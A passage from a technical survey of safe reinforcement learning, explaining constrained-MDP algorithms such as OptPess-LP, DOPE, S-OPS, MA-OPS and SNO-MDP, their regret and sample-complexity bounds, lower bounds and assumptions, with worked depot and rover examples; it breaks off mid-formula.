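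Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable ceiling always exists and equals the remaining cost of an optimal policy. Since the agent doesn't know that policy, they construct a ceiling from a bound on the allowance that each state could need. Their theorem guarantees that this ceiling admits an optimal policy only if the known safe policy is close to an optimal one. This condition is strict, because for episodes of at most 10 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a margin of 0.05, the probabilities that the two policies give any action can differ by at most 0.00025. Safety does not require this closeness, since every valid ceiling keeps the agent within the limit.

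The inequality also contains p and c, which a learning agent has to estimate. Chow and colleagues derive learning algorithms for that case, but an agent that underestimates the cost can accept an unsafe policy.

### OptPess-LP, line by line

An algorithm that guarantees safety in an unknown environment has to allow for errors in its estimates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) do this with the OptPess-LP algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. They list one earlier algorithm with zero violation, C-UCRL, which requires known transition probabilities.

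OptPess-LP takes as inputs the number of episodes K, an accepted probability δ that the guarantee fails, the limit α, the known safe policy π⁰ and its cost β. The environment has S states and A actions, and expected rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. Before each episode, the agent updates its estimates from all earlier episodes. The estimated transition probability p̂_h(s′ | s, a) is the share of times that taking action a in state s at step h led to s′. r̂ and ĉ are the average reward and cost that the agent observed on those occasions.

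It then computes a confidence width for each state, action and step:

$$b_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16\, S^2 A H K / \delta)}{\max\{N_h(s,a),\, 1\}}} ,$$

where N_h(s, a) is the number of past visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true reward, cost and transition probability stays within this width of its estimate in all K episodes.

The next line raises every cost estimate and every reward estimate:

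$$\text{pessimistic cost} = \hat{c} + (1 + HS)\, b , \qquad \text{optimistic reward} = \hat{r} + (1 + HS)\Big(1 + \frac{4H}{d}\Big) b .$$

In the factor 1 + HS, the 1 covers the error in the estimated cost, and the HS covers errors in the transition probabilities. Each of the S probabilities may be wrong by b, and each next state may lead to a future cost as high as H, so the expected future cost may be wrong by as much as HSb. The reward bonus is even larger, for a reason given in the proof.

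The agent then computes the total pessimistic cost of π⁰ under the estimated transitions. If this cost is at least (α + β)/2, the agent chooses π⁰. Otherwise it solves the linear program from Altman's method, using the estimates in place of the true values, to find a policy that maximises optimistic reward while keeping pessimistic cost at or below α. The agent runs the chosen policy for one episode, records every state, action, reward and cost, and starts again.

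A threshold halfway between β and α guarantees that the agent can explore. Once the pessimistic cost of π⁰ is below this threshold, at least half of the margin between β and α remains, so policies that differ slightly from π⁰ also pass the test. If the agent started exploring when π⁰ only just passed, π⁰ might be the only policy available.

For the depot, with one step, two routes, a million planned trips and δ = 5%, the logarithm is about 20.3. Suppose the estimated cost of the slow route is 0.05. Its pessimistic cost is then 0.05 + 2b, which falls below 0.075 only after about 130,000 slow trips. At that point the fast route, which the vehicle has never taken, has a pessimistic cost of about 9, although its true cost cannot exceed 1. The linear program therefore allows the fast route on at most 0.28% of trips. That share grows as more trips on both routes reduce the widths.

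### The guarantee and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost within α and

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left( \frac{H^3}{d} \sqrt{S^3 A K} \;+\; \frac{H^5 S^3 A}{\min\{d,\, d^2\}} \right) ,$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. As K grows, the average loss per episode falls towards zero, in proportion to 1/√K. The optimistic algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, which do exceed the limit during learning, have a leading term smaller by a factor of H/d. That factor is the price of zero violation in this bound.

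Safety is guaranteed when all the confidence widths hold, because the true cost of a policy then cannot exceed its pessimistic cost. Every solution of the linear program is therefore within the limit, and π⁰ is within it by assumption.

The agent runs π⁰ in at most order H⁴S³A/min{d, d²} episodes, and each adds at most H to the regret, which gives the second term of the bound. In the remaining episodes, the regret comes from estimation errors, which shrink like 1/√N. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K, their sum grows with √K.

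Pessimism can exclude the best safe policy π* for a long time. To show that this adds no further loss, Liu and colleagues consider a mixture that runs π* with probability γ and π⁰ otherwise. Because of the margin, some γ above zero passes the pessimistic test, and the largest such γ approaches 1 as the widths become small compared with d. The mixture earns at most (1 − γ)H less reward than π*. The bonus of 4H/d is large enough to make up for this, so the policy the agent chooses always has an optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of π*. But the agent also pursues unfamiliar actions in proportion to this bonus, so the regret depends on 1/d.

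Zero violation is possible here because the algorithm is given the safe policy itself. A companion algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses only the knowledge that some policy with cost β exists. It violates the limit in early episodes, but Liu and colleagues prove that its total violation stays below a constant however long learning lasts. In that total, episodes under the limit cancel episodes over it.

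### DOPE and DOPE+

A penalty of (1 + HS)b can keep an agent using its safe policy for a very long time. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) saw this happen when they implemented OptPess-LP, and they designed an algorithm that explores more readily.

OptPess-LP plans with the single estimate p̂, while DOPE chooses both a policy and a set of transition probabilities within the confidence intervals to maximize the optimistic reward. If a little-used road might lead to a profitable district more often than in the records, DOPE plans as though it does, and the agent takes the road and learns whether this is true. The problem is still a linear program when its unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state, action and next state.

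This extra optimism does not let the true cost exceed α, even though DOPE checks the limit under favourable transition probabilities. Bura and colleagues show that the true cost exceeds the cost under those probabilities by at most H times the sum of the transition widths that the policy encounters, and DOPE has already added that amount to the pessimistic cost.

DOPE also uses narrower intervals, whose width depends on the estimate itself:

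$$\sqrt{\frac{4\, \hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\, \ell}{n}} + \frac{14\, \ell}{3n} ,$$

with n visits and a logarithmic factor ℓ. Rare and near-certain transitions vary little from sample to sample, so fewer observations are enough to estimate them. For an estimated probability of 1%, a million visits and ℓ = 20, the width is about 0.001, while the formula in OptPess-LP gives about 0.0045 for the same logarithmic factor. Summed over all next states, the main part of these widths grows with √S instead of S.

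The regret bound therefore falls by a factor of √S, to a leading term of H³S√(AK)/d. With 10,000 states, this is a hundredfold reduction. DOPE runs its safe policy for a fixed initial period, of order S²AH⁴/d² episodes, rather than testing it before each episode. The margin therefore still determines how long the agent must wait before it learns anything about other policies.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in this argument. The linear program must remain solvable after the initial period, so the proof requires that the penalty never rise as data accumulate. But the penalty contains p̂, which rises when the agent first observes a transition, and the penalty can rise with it. The program could then become unsolvable in a later episode, and DOPE doesn't specify a policy for that case. Yu and colleagues call the issue minor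 and fix it with a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits.

DOPE+ reduces the dependence on the episode length H from H³ to H^2.5. DOPE assumes that a transition error at any step could change future cost by as much as H, but the effect cannot be that large at every step. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². By the law of total variance, the contributions of the H steps add up to this variance. The average contribution is therefore at most of order H, and the typical effect of one step is about √H.

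The main factor in the penalty then falls from 2H to 8√H, which is an improvement only for episodes of more than 16 steps. The new penalty also includes other terms, one of which is 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With 100 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, a million episodes and δ = 5%, this term stays above 1 until the agent has visited the same state and action about six trillion times. The new bound is therefore better in the long run but gives no useful guarantee for a million episodes.

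When the margin is proportional to the episode length H, the DOPE+ bound has the best possible dependence on H, because it matches the dependence on H in a lower bound for learning without any constraint. The DOPE+ bound is still larger than that lower bound by a factor of √S.

### The mixing rule of S-OPS

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, S-OPS, explores from the first episode. It also handles a harder problem, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, as delivery fees might. Regret then compares the agent with the single safe policy that would have earned the most over all episodes.

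S-OPS selects each new policy optimistically, even with respect to safety. Before each episode, it considers all policies that would meet the limit if costs were at the low end of their confidence intervals and transition probabilities took some plausible values. With high probability, this set always contains every truly safe policy, including the best one. The algorithm then picks a policy from the set that is close to the previous one but shifted towards actions that have recently done well.

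The new policy may well be unsafe, so S-OPS draws a random number before the episode and runs either the new policy or the known safe one from start to finish. Let w be the worst plausible cost of the new policy. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies the highest plausible cost of each state and action by the highest plausible probability of reaching them. It then adds up the products and caps the total at H. If the agent runs the safe policy with probability λ, its expected cost is at most λβ + (1 − λ)w. Setting this equal to α gives

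$$\lambda = \frac{w - \alpha}{w - \beta} , \qquad 1 - \lambda = \frac{d}{w - \beta} ,$$

and λ is zero when w is already within the limit. With several constraints, the agent uses the largest λ that any of them requires.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the share of an untried policy starts at about 5%, as in the earlier depot example, and rises as data accumulate and w falls:

| Worst plausible cost w of the new policy | Share of episodes in which it runs |
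|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 or less | 100% |

If the new policy always takes the fast route, w approaches the true cost of 0.3 and the share approaches 20%, which is the best mixture for this example. S-OPS also explores much sooner than OptPess-LP, which in the same example makes about 130,000 slow trips before it allows the fast route on 0.28% of trips. This is partly because S-OPS caps w at the highest possible cost and OptPess-LP does not.

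Stradi and colleagues prove that S-OPS is safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ. Here "safe" means that the expected cost is within the limit when averaged over the random draw that selects the policy. The mixture counts mathematically as one policy, but a passenger may not consider the vehicle safe once the draw has selected the new policy, which may crash every time. OptPess-LP and DOPE also randomise, but within a policy, action by action.

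The original proof gave a regret bound proportional to √K/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove √K/d for the same algorithm. Their improvement rests on a rearrangement of the mixing rule:

$$\lambda\, d = (1 - \lambda)(w - \alpha) .$$

The agent runs the safe policy with probability λ and loses at most H in an episode when it does, so the expected loss from this choice is at most λH = (H/d)(1 − λ)(w − α). The excess w − α comes from estimation error, because the new policy meets the limit under optimistic estimates. The new policy runs with probability 1 − λ, and each run produces data that reduce the error. The errors weighted by this probability therefore sum to order √K, and the bound divides this sum by the margin d only once.

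Their leading term is H²X√(AK)/d, where X counts each state separately at every step. With S states at each of H steps, X is HS, so the term becomes H³S√(AK)/d. This is the same as for DOPE, even though the rewards may now change arbitrarily. Another algorithm by Zuo and Stradi, MA-OPS, first uses the known safe policy to find another with a larger margin, then relies on that one.

### Large state spaces

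The linear programs in OptPess-LP and DOPE are far too large to solve when the model has 10¹² states, as the drone's does. The agent would also never visit most of those states, so it has to apply what it observes in one state to similar states.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends zero violation to linear CMDPs. In these models, D known features describe each state and action, and the value functions are weighted sums of these features. The agent learns the weights, so its uncertainty depends on D and not on the number of states. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the best earlier algorithm for this setting exceeded the limit during learning and needed on the order of K^H computations, or 10³⁰ for K = 1,000 episodes of H = 10 steps.

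The central question is again how often the agent must run the known safe policy. The agent cannot explore while running it, and running it in a fixed share of episodes would make regret grow in proportion to K. Kitamura and colleagues let the agent run the safe policy only when it is unsure of that policy's safety, that is, when the confidence width of the policy's cost exceeds half the margin. Otherwise, the agent chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the pessimistic test.

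In the one-step version of the problem, the number of runs of the safe policy is provably at most of order D²(ln K)²/d². Each run gives the agent more information about the features that the safe policy relies on, as do runs of other policies with similar features. In a space of D dimensions, the same policy's results can therefore differ substantially from the agent's predictions only a limited number of times. Increasing K from a thousand episodes to a million multiplies (ln K)² by four.

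OPSE-LCMDP, the version for full episodes, uses the same rule. Instead of solving a linear program, it scores each action in a state by combining the action's optimistic reward with its pessimistic cost, and it chooses actions with higher scores more often. A single number sets the weight of safety in the score. The algorithm finds a suitable weight by repeatedly halving an interval, and it needs scores only for the states the agent enters.

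Its leading regret term is √(D⁵H⁸K)/d. Another algorithm in the comparison by Kitamura and colleagues achieves √(D³H⁴K)/d, but under a constraint that must hold at every step. They object that such constraints can be too strict. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of linearity. If the chosen features leave out something that affects safety, such as ice on the road, the agent cannot distinguish situations that differ in danger. Its confidence intervals then shrink around a wrong estimate, and the theorem no longer applies.

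### What the guarantees take for granted

All of these proofs start with a policy that someone else has shown to be safe. Most require the exact value of β, although Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound. Liu and colleagues explain how to get this bound by running the policy until its average cost is clearly below α. In the depot example, this takes at most about 112,000 slow trips. Measuring β this way reduces reward but doesn't compromise safety, provided the policy is in fact safe.

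If the operator is wrong about the safe policy's cost, the algorithms do not correct the mistake. Suppose the slow route actually costs 0.12, above the limit of 0.1, but the operator believes it costs 0.05. The pessimistic cost of the slow route will almost certainly never fall below 0.075, so OptPess-LP keeps choosing that route and exceeds the limit on every trip. A smaller error can also cause violations. If the true cost is 0.08 and S-OPS uses 0.05, mixing in an untried policy that always crashes raises the expected cost to about 0.128.

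The guarantees also require resets, which the Heaven or Hell problem lacks, and the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay the same from one episode to the next. S-OPS lets the rewards change but not the costs. A winter that makes every road more dangerous breaks this assumption, and the confidence intervals don't widen in response, because their widths depend on the amount of data and not on its age. After a million summer trips, an agent would have narrow intervals around crash rates that are too low for January.

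Even when every assumption holds, the theorems limit only the expected cost. An operator who cannot accept one crash in ten trips has to lower α, which also shrinks the margin d. With a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips and a safe policy that crashes half that often, d is 0.00005. The mixing rule of S-OPS then permits an untried policy with w = 1 on only one trip in 20,000. OptPess-LP, whose initial period grows with 1/d², would need more than 130 billion trips on the slow route before trying anything else.

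Finally, the limit does not cover harms that nobody records as a safety cost, such as frightening cyclists, just as a shield does not block unsafe states that nobody marked. The known safe policy may avoid such harms anyway, perhaps because its designers drove considerately. A new policy can meet every recorded limit and still cause them, because neither its reward nor its safety cost gives the agent an incentive to avoid them.

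## Proved lower limits on lost reward and extra data

OptPess-LP, DOPE+ and S-OPS all keep an agent within its cost limit, and their proved regret bounds all grow as the margin d shrinks. These are upper bounds, so another algorithm might lose less reward. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, meaning a proof that every algorithm that meets the safety requirement must lose at least a certain amount of reward in some environment.

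Zuo and Stradi prove both kinds of bound for agents that start from a known safe policy, and the two bounds depend on the margins and the number of episodes in the same way. In the long run, the loss depends less on d than on the Slater margin ρ, the largest margin any policy in the environment can achieve.

### A safe search for a larger margin

The known safe policy may run much closer to the limit than necessary. Suppose the limit is α = 0.6 and the operator's usual policy costs 0.59, so d = 0.01, while an untried policy costs only 0.1, so ρ = 0.5. With few records, the operator may also underestimate the margin. For example, their upper bound on the policy's cost might be 0.59 when its true cost is 0.3.

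S-OPS keeps the same safe policy for all T episodes (the number written K in the previous section), and its regret grows like √T/d. The newer algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, paying no attention to reward. It then runs S-OPS with that policy in place of the original. The search repeats these steps:

1. Compute the largest margin that any policy could have if safety costs were at the low end of their confidence intervals and the transition probabilities took their most favourable plausible values. With high probability this figure, ρ_high, is at least ρ.
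2. Take the policy that reaches ρ_high and compute its worst plausible cost w. Its true margin is then at least ρ_low = α − w.
3. Stop and keep the original safe policy if d is at least half of ρ_high. Stop and adopt the new policy if ρ_low is at least half of ρ_high.
4. Otherwise, choose at random before each episode between the new policy and the original one, using the mixing rule of S-OPS. Once the new policy has run, add its data and return to step 1.

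Because ρ_high is at least ρ, the search always ends with a margin of at least ρ/2. The mixing rule keeps every episode of the search within the limit, even if the new policy would exceed it on its own.

The search is short because each run of a new policy reduces the uncertainty. While the search continues, ρ_low is below half of ρ_high, so the gap between them is more than ρ/2. Zuo and Stradi prove that the gaps over n runs add up to at most about C√n, where C depends on the size of the environment. So nρ/2 is less than C√n, and n is less than 4C²/ρ².

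The agent also has to run the original policy between these trials. The mixing rule implies that it does so (w − α)/d times on average before each trial of a policy that might exceed the limit. The excess w − α is never larger than the gap, and the gaps add up to at most order 1/ρ, so the waiting takes order 1/(dρ) episodes. This is also the length of the whole search, because d is never larger than ρ. Total regret is then of order

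$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho} .$$

For T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T/d is 100,000 and the new bound is 2,000 + 200 = 2,200, about 45 times smaller.

But the dropped factors are large. With them included, the search takes up to order H²X²A/(dρ) episodes, where X counts each state separately at every step. With 100 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, X is 1,000 and the formula gives four trillion episodes for the same margins. An agent with a million episodes might spend all of them searching. This is a worst case, and Zuo and Stradi report no experiments showing how long the search takes in practice.

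The cost limit α also restricts how much the search can help, because safety costs are never negative and so no margin can exceed α. In the depot example, α is 0.1 and the slow route already has a margin of 0.05, so even a perfectly safe third route could at most halve the leading term. MA-OPS helps most when the limit is high and the known safe policy only just meets it.

### Why every safe algorithm loses this much

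Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound for any algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, stays within the limit in every episode. For margins d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/16 and at least 1/(dρ) episodes, there is an environment in which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The calculation with ρ = 0.5 illustrates only the upper bound, because the lower bound is proved for ρ ≤ 1/8.

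The proof uses environments with one step and three actions. In the depot example, the actions are routes, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5.

The proof of the 1/(dρ) term uses three routes. The known safe route earns no reward and crashes with probability 0.5 − d. Two new routes, A and B, each earn a reward of 1. In one world, A crashes with probability 0.5 − ρ and B with probability 0.5 + 2ρ. In a second world, these probabilities are swapped. If d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the known route crashes 49% of the time, one new route 40% and the other 70%.

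Until the agent has learned which world it is in, it has to choose policies that are safe in both. Averaged over the two worlds, each new route crashes with probability 0.5 + ρ/2. If the agent takes the new routes with total probability p, safety in both worlds therefore requires

$$(1-p)(0.5-d) + p\,(0.5 + \rho/2) \le 0.5 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{2d}{\rho + 2d} .$$

With these margins, the agent may take a new route on one trip in six. If d were 0.001, it could do so on only one trip in 51. In both cases, it earns nothing on the other trips.

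The crash rates of the new routes differ by 3ρ, and detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ρ² trips. At most a fraction 2d/ρ of the episodes provides any information, so the agent needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to find the safe new route. The safety requirement limits how much data the agent can collect, so better analysis would not help much.

The term √T/ρ comes from a different pair of worlds, in which the agent loses reward because it can't reliably tell them apart. The best route earns 1 and the other two earn one half. In one world the best route's crash rate is exactly 50%, so the agent could safely take it on every trip. In the other world the rate is higher by 1/(8√T), too small a difference to detect reliably in T trips.

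The agent must therefore behave as if the excess were real and offset it with trips on safer routes. If the excess is e and the safest route is ρ below the limit, these trips must make up at least e/(e + ρ) of all trips. Over a million trips with ρ = 0.1, e is 0.000125 and the share is about one trip in 800. The agent loses half a unit of reward on each of these roughly 1,250 trips, or about 620 units in total. A larger ρ reduces the loss because each trip on the safest route offsets more of the excess.

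Stradi and colleagues had already proved the √T/ρ term, which also holds for algorithms that sometimes exceed the limit, provided their total violation grows more slowly than √T. Zuo and Stradi add the 1/(dρ) term, which arises because the algorithm starts from a poor safe policy and must never exceed the limit.

Because the hard examples have only one step and three actions, they don't show how regret must grow with the number of states or the length of an episode. The result also dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The gap in the proof for DOPE became known about three years after that algorithm appeared.

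### Data needed for a policy that meets the limit

Regret adds up losses during learning, but an operator who trains an agent in a simulator may care only about the final policy and the amount of data needed to find it, called the sample complexity. Researchers use two standards for the final policy. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward must be within ε of the best safe policy's, and its safety cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement, but the safety cost must not exceed the limit.

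Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared these standards for an agent that can ask a simulator for the result of any action in any state. A learner on a real road can't do this, because it has to drive to a state before it can try anything there. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, cover that case. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs the following number of episodes, up to constants and logarithms:

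$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} , \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \rho^2} .$$

The relaxed figure equals the proven minimum for learning with no safety constraint. The strict figure is (H/ρ)² times as large. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formulas give 40 million episodes for the relaxed case and 16 billion for the strict case.

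The extra factor arises because the agent must estimate safety costs more finely. An agent with imperfect estimates can be sure of meeting α only if it plans with a lower limit, α − Δ, where Δ is at least as large as its estimation error. Lowering the limit costs reward. To see how much, mix the best safe policy with the policy whose margin is ρ, and run the latter with probability Δ/ρ. The mixture's cost is at most

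$$\Big(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\rho}\Big)\alpha + \frac{\Delta}{\rho}(\alpha - \rho) = \alpha - \Delta ,$$

and it earns at most HΔ/ρ less than the best safe policy, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. To keep this loss below ε/2, the agent needs Δ = ρε/(2H), which is the value that Liu, Li and Yang use. It must therefore estimate safety costs to within about ρε/(2H) instead of ε. Errors shrink like one over the square root of the amount of data, so an estimate that is H/ρ times as accurate takes (H/ρ)² times as much data.

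In the original two-route example, the best mixture earns 6.8 under a limit of 0.1, and lowering the limit reduces the reward by 16 times the change. An operator who accepts a loss of 0.1 can therefore lower the limit by 0.00625. Estimating a crash rate near 10% to within 0.00625, at 95% confidence, takes about 8,900 trips. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes only about 35, but a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 crashes twice as often as the operator allows.

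Relaxed feasibility therefore needs less data than strict feasibility mainly because it uses the same tolerance for reward and safety. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ. If an operator sets the safety tolerance as low as ρε/H, the relaxed problem should need about as much data as the strict one.

No algorithm can avoid the extra data in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues prove that with a simulator and discounted rewards, strict feasibility requires at least order

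$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5 \varepsilon^2 \rho^2}$$

samples, where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Their proof uses a family of SA + 1 environments. One is a reference, and each of the others differs from it in a single transition probability, for one state and one action. An algorithm that misses the difference can return a policy that exceeds the limit or earns too little, so it has to examine every combination of state and action at fine resolution.

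The bound for learning with a simulator also applies to learning on a real road. A simulator can play out whole episodes, so an algorithm that needed less data than the bound on the road could do the same in the simulator, which the proof rules out.

Strict feasibility does not make training safe, though. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang assumes safety costs at the low end of their plausible range when it explores, so its training policies can exceed the limit. Its final policy picks one of those training policies at random for each episode. The algorithm guarantees only that the average cost over this random choice is within α, so some of the policies may exceed α on their own.

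### When nobody supplies the safe policy

A safe policy may exist but be unknown. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that in this case, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every episode with high probability and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, T. This is true even in problems with a single state. Two algorithms allow some violations at the start but keep the total number of violations below a constant, however many episodes follow.

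| Algorithm | What the agent is given | Violation during learning | Regret for margins below 1, other factors dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-OPS | A safe policy with margin d | None | √T/d |
| MA-OPS | A safe policy with margin d | None | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Only the cost β of some safe policy | A constant, after offsetting | √T/d |
| CV-OPS | Only the fact that a safe policy exists | A constant, without offsetting | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |

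Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-PrimalDual alongside OptPess-LP. Before each episode, OptPess-PrimalDual finds the policy that maximizes reward minus a weight times the safety cost, which requires only backward induction. The weight rises when the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Optimistic cost estimates alone would let the total violation grow with the square root of the number of episodes. To prevent this, the algorithm lowers the limit in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k. These reductions also add up to about the square root of the number of episodes, so they can offset the errors. In the first episodes, the reduction may exceed the limit itself, so that no policy could meet the lowered limit, but the primal-dual method still returns a policy to run.

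The constant that bounds the total violation can be large because it contains the factor H⁵S³A/d². For the two routes at the depot with d = 0.05, this factor is 800, which would be 800 more crashes than the limit allows, before constants and logarithms. Episodes under the limit offset some of the excess in this total, so the number of excess crashes in the dangerous early period could be higher.

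CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, counts only the amounts by which costs exceed their limits. First, one learner tries to keep safety costs low while a second puts more weight on whichever constraint the policies violate most. This search ends when the average measured cost is far enough below every limit that chance and learning errors cannot explain the difference. CV-OPS then gives S-OPS a random choice among all the policies it has tried to use as the known safe policy, with an estimated margin of at least ρ/2.

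This search takes at most order 1/ρ⁴ episodes, during which the agent may exceed the limit. For ρ = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Given a safe policy with a margin of 0.01, MA-OPS would need order 1,000 episodes and would stay within the limit throughout. Even a poor safe policy is therefore valuable, because the agent can mix it with policies that may be unsafe.

Whether a constant total violation is acceptable depends on the harm. A delivery company can accept a fixed amount of overtime or excess fuel while its software learns. Crashes are harder to accept, and they would happen at the start, when the company has the least evidence that the system works.

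### A cost limit of zero

If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, an operator who wants no crashes sets α = 0, because an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every number is zero.

When α = 0, no policy has a positive margin α − V_c(π), because every policy's expected cost is at least 0. The largest margin, ρ, is 0 if there is a policy with zero expected cost. All of the bounds above divide by a margin, so they give no guarantee in this case. Zuo and Stradi exclude it by assuming that β is below α, and Liu and colleagues exclude it by requiring a limit above zero.

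The difficulty is more than a gap in the proofs. Suppose that a known safe action never causes a crash and earns nothing, and that an untried action earns 1. In one world the untried action is harmless, and in another it causes a crash with some probability q above zero. Consider the first policy that gives the untried action any chance at all:

- Until the agent adopts such a policy, its data are the same in both worlds, so the probability that it ever adopts one is also the same.
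- In the dangerous world, adopting it breaks the limit at once, however small q and the chance of taking the action may be.
- An algorithm that stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ can therefore adopt such a policy with probability at most δ, in either world.

In the harmless world, the agent therefore earns nothing in any of the T episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, and its regret is T. This argument fails when the limit is positive, because a policy that takes the untried action rarely enough stays within the limit even if the action always causes a crash.

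The S-OPS mixing rule gives the same result, because it runs a policy that may be unsafe with probability d/(w − β), which is zero when d is zero. Crash counts from elsewhere would not change this, since no number of crash-free trips can prove that the crash rate is zero.

A very small positive limit α avoids the division by zero, but the bound is hardly more useful. If α is one in a million, ρ is at most one in a million, so √T/ρ is at least a million times √T. In a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound this large is informative only after more than a trillion episodes.

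An agent with a limit of zero therefore needs information that lets it judge an action before trying it, such as the model a shield uses.

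## Results with less prior knowledge: safe starting states and mentors

In some environments, nobody can specify the full constraint or test a safe policy beforehand. The operators of a Mars rover, for example, have no images sharp enough to mark every dangerous slope before landing. They may still know that the ground under the rover is safe and that steepness changes gradually from one spot to the next. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used these two facts to build SNO-MDP, an algorithm that lets the agent judge whether a state is safe before entering it, as a cost limit of zero requires.

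The agent needs a safe starting state to have a permissible first move. It also needs a bound on how fast safety changes between states, because otherwise measuring safety in one state gives it no information about the next.

### How the certified region grows

The constraint here is state-wise. Each state s has a safety cost c(s), such as the steepness of the ground, and the agent must never enter a state whose cost exceeds α. (In this setting α limits each state, not a whole episode.) The agent also knows a number L such that the costs of two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let c_high(s′) be the highest plausible cost of a state s′ that the agent has already certified as safe. A new state s passes the cost test if, for at least one such s′,

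$$c_{\text{high}}(s') + L \cdot \text{dist}(s, s') \;\le\; \alpha .$$

Suppose slope is measured as rise divided by run, the limit is 0.55 (about 29 degrees) and L is 0.08 per cell. If the agent knows that a certified cell's slope is at most 0.30, every cell within a distance of three passes, since 0.30 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.54. If the upper bound is 0.40, only the adjacent cells pass, and if it is 0.50, none do. The region therefore spreads quickly over gentle ground and tends to stop short of the true boundary.

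At the start, c_high equals α in the starting states, so the agent cannot certify any other states until it has measured there. Each measurement narrows the range of plausible costs. More cells then pass the test, and the agent can drive to them and measure again.

The agent can get stuck in a state that passes the cost test. Suppose the rover can roll off a ledge onto a flat shelf but cannot climb back, and every other way off the shelf is too steep. SNO-MDP therefore adds a state to the certified region only if the agent can enter the state in one move from that region (reachable) and can get back to the region through states that pass the cost test (returnable). This is stricter than the safe set of a shield, which would include the shelf because a rover that stays there avoids every unsafe state.

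Both checks require the agent to know where each action leads. Wachi and Sui assume that it does and that no action has a random outcome. The agent therefore has the part of a shield's model that describes movement, but not the part that marks unsafe states. On loose sand, where the wheels slip, it would not know exactly where its actions lead either.

### Exploring first and earning reward later

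In its first stage, SNO-MDP ignores reward and expands the region of states certified as safe. The agent goes to the certified state with the most uncertain safety cost among those from which the region might still grow, and repeats this until it has estimated all of those costs to a chosen accuracy. In the second stage, the agent stays inside the region and searches for reward using optimistic estimates of reward. The region is now fixed, so uncertainty about safety no longer affects the planning.

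Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, every state the agent enters in either stage is safe. This is stronger than OptPess-LP's zero-violation guarantee, which limits only a policy's expected cost. They also prove that, after a bounded number of steps, the agent earns nearly as much as the best policy confined to the largest region it could safely have certified from its starting states. If the most valuable rocks lie beyond steep ground, the agent never reaches them, and the comparison excludes the reward it misses.

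The first stage can waste a lot of time exploring states that would not improve the reward. Wachi and Sui therefore add a stopping rule, ES². During exploration, the agent computes a second plan using the lowest plausible reward for states inside the certified region and the highest plausible reward for states outside it that might be safe. If even this plan stays inside the region, expanding the region could not improve the result much, so the agent moves on to the second stage. The rule affects only the reward and the time spent, since the agent visits only certified states with or without it.

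### CoLSafe-MDP

SNO-MDP estimates costs and rewards with Gaussian processes, which predict the value at an unvisited point and the uncertainty of that prediction. Their computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two stages and the checks for reachability and returnability but replaces the Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of states within a radius R, so the time per update does not depend on the number of earlier measurements.

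If all N measurements within the radius have equal weight, the true cost differs from their average by at most

$$LR + \frac{\sigma \sqrt{1+N}}{N} \sqrt{2 \ln\!\left( \frac{2S\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta} \right)}$$

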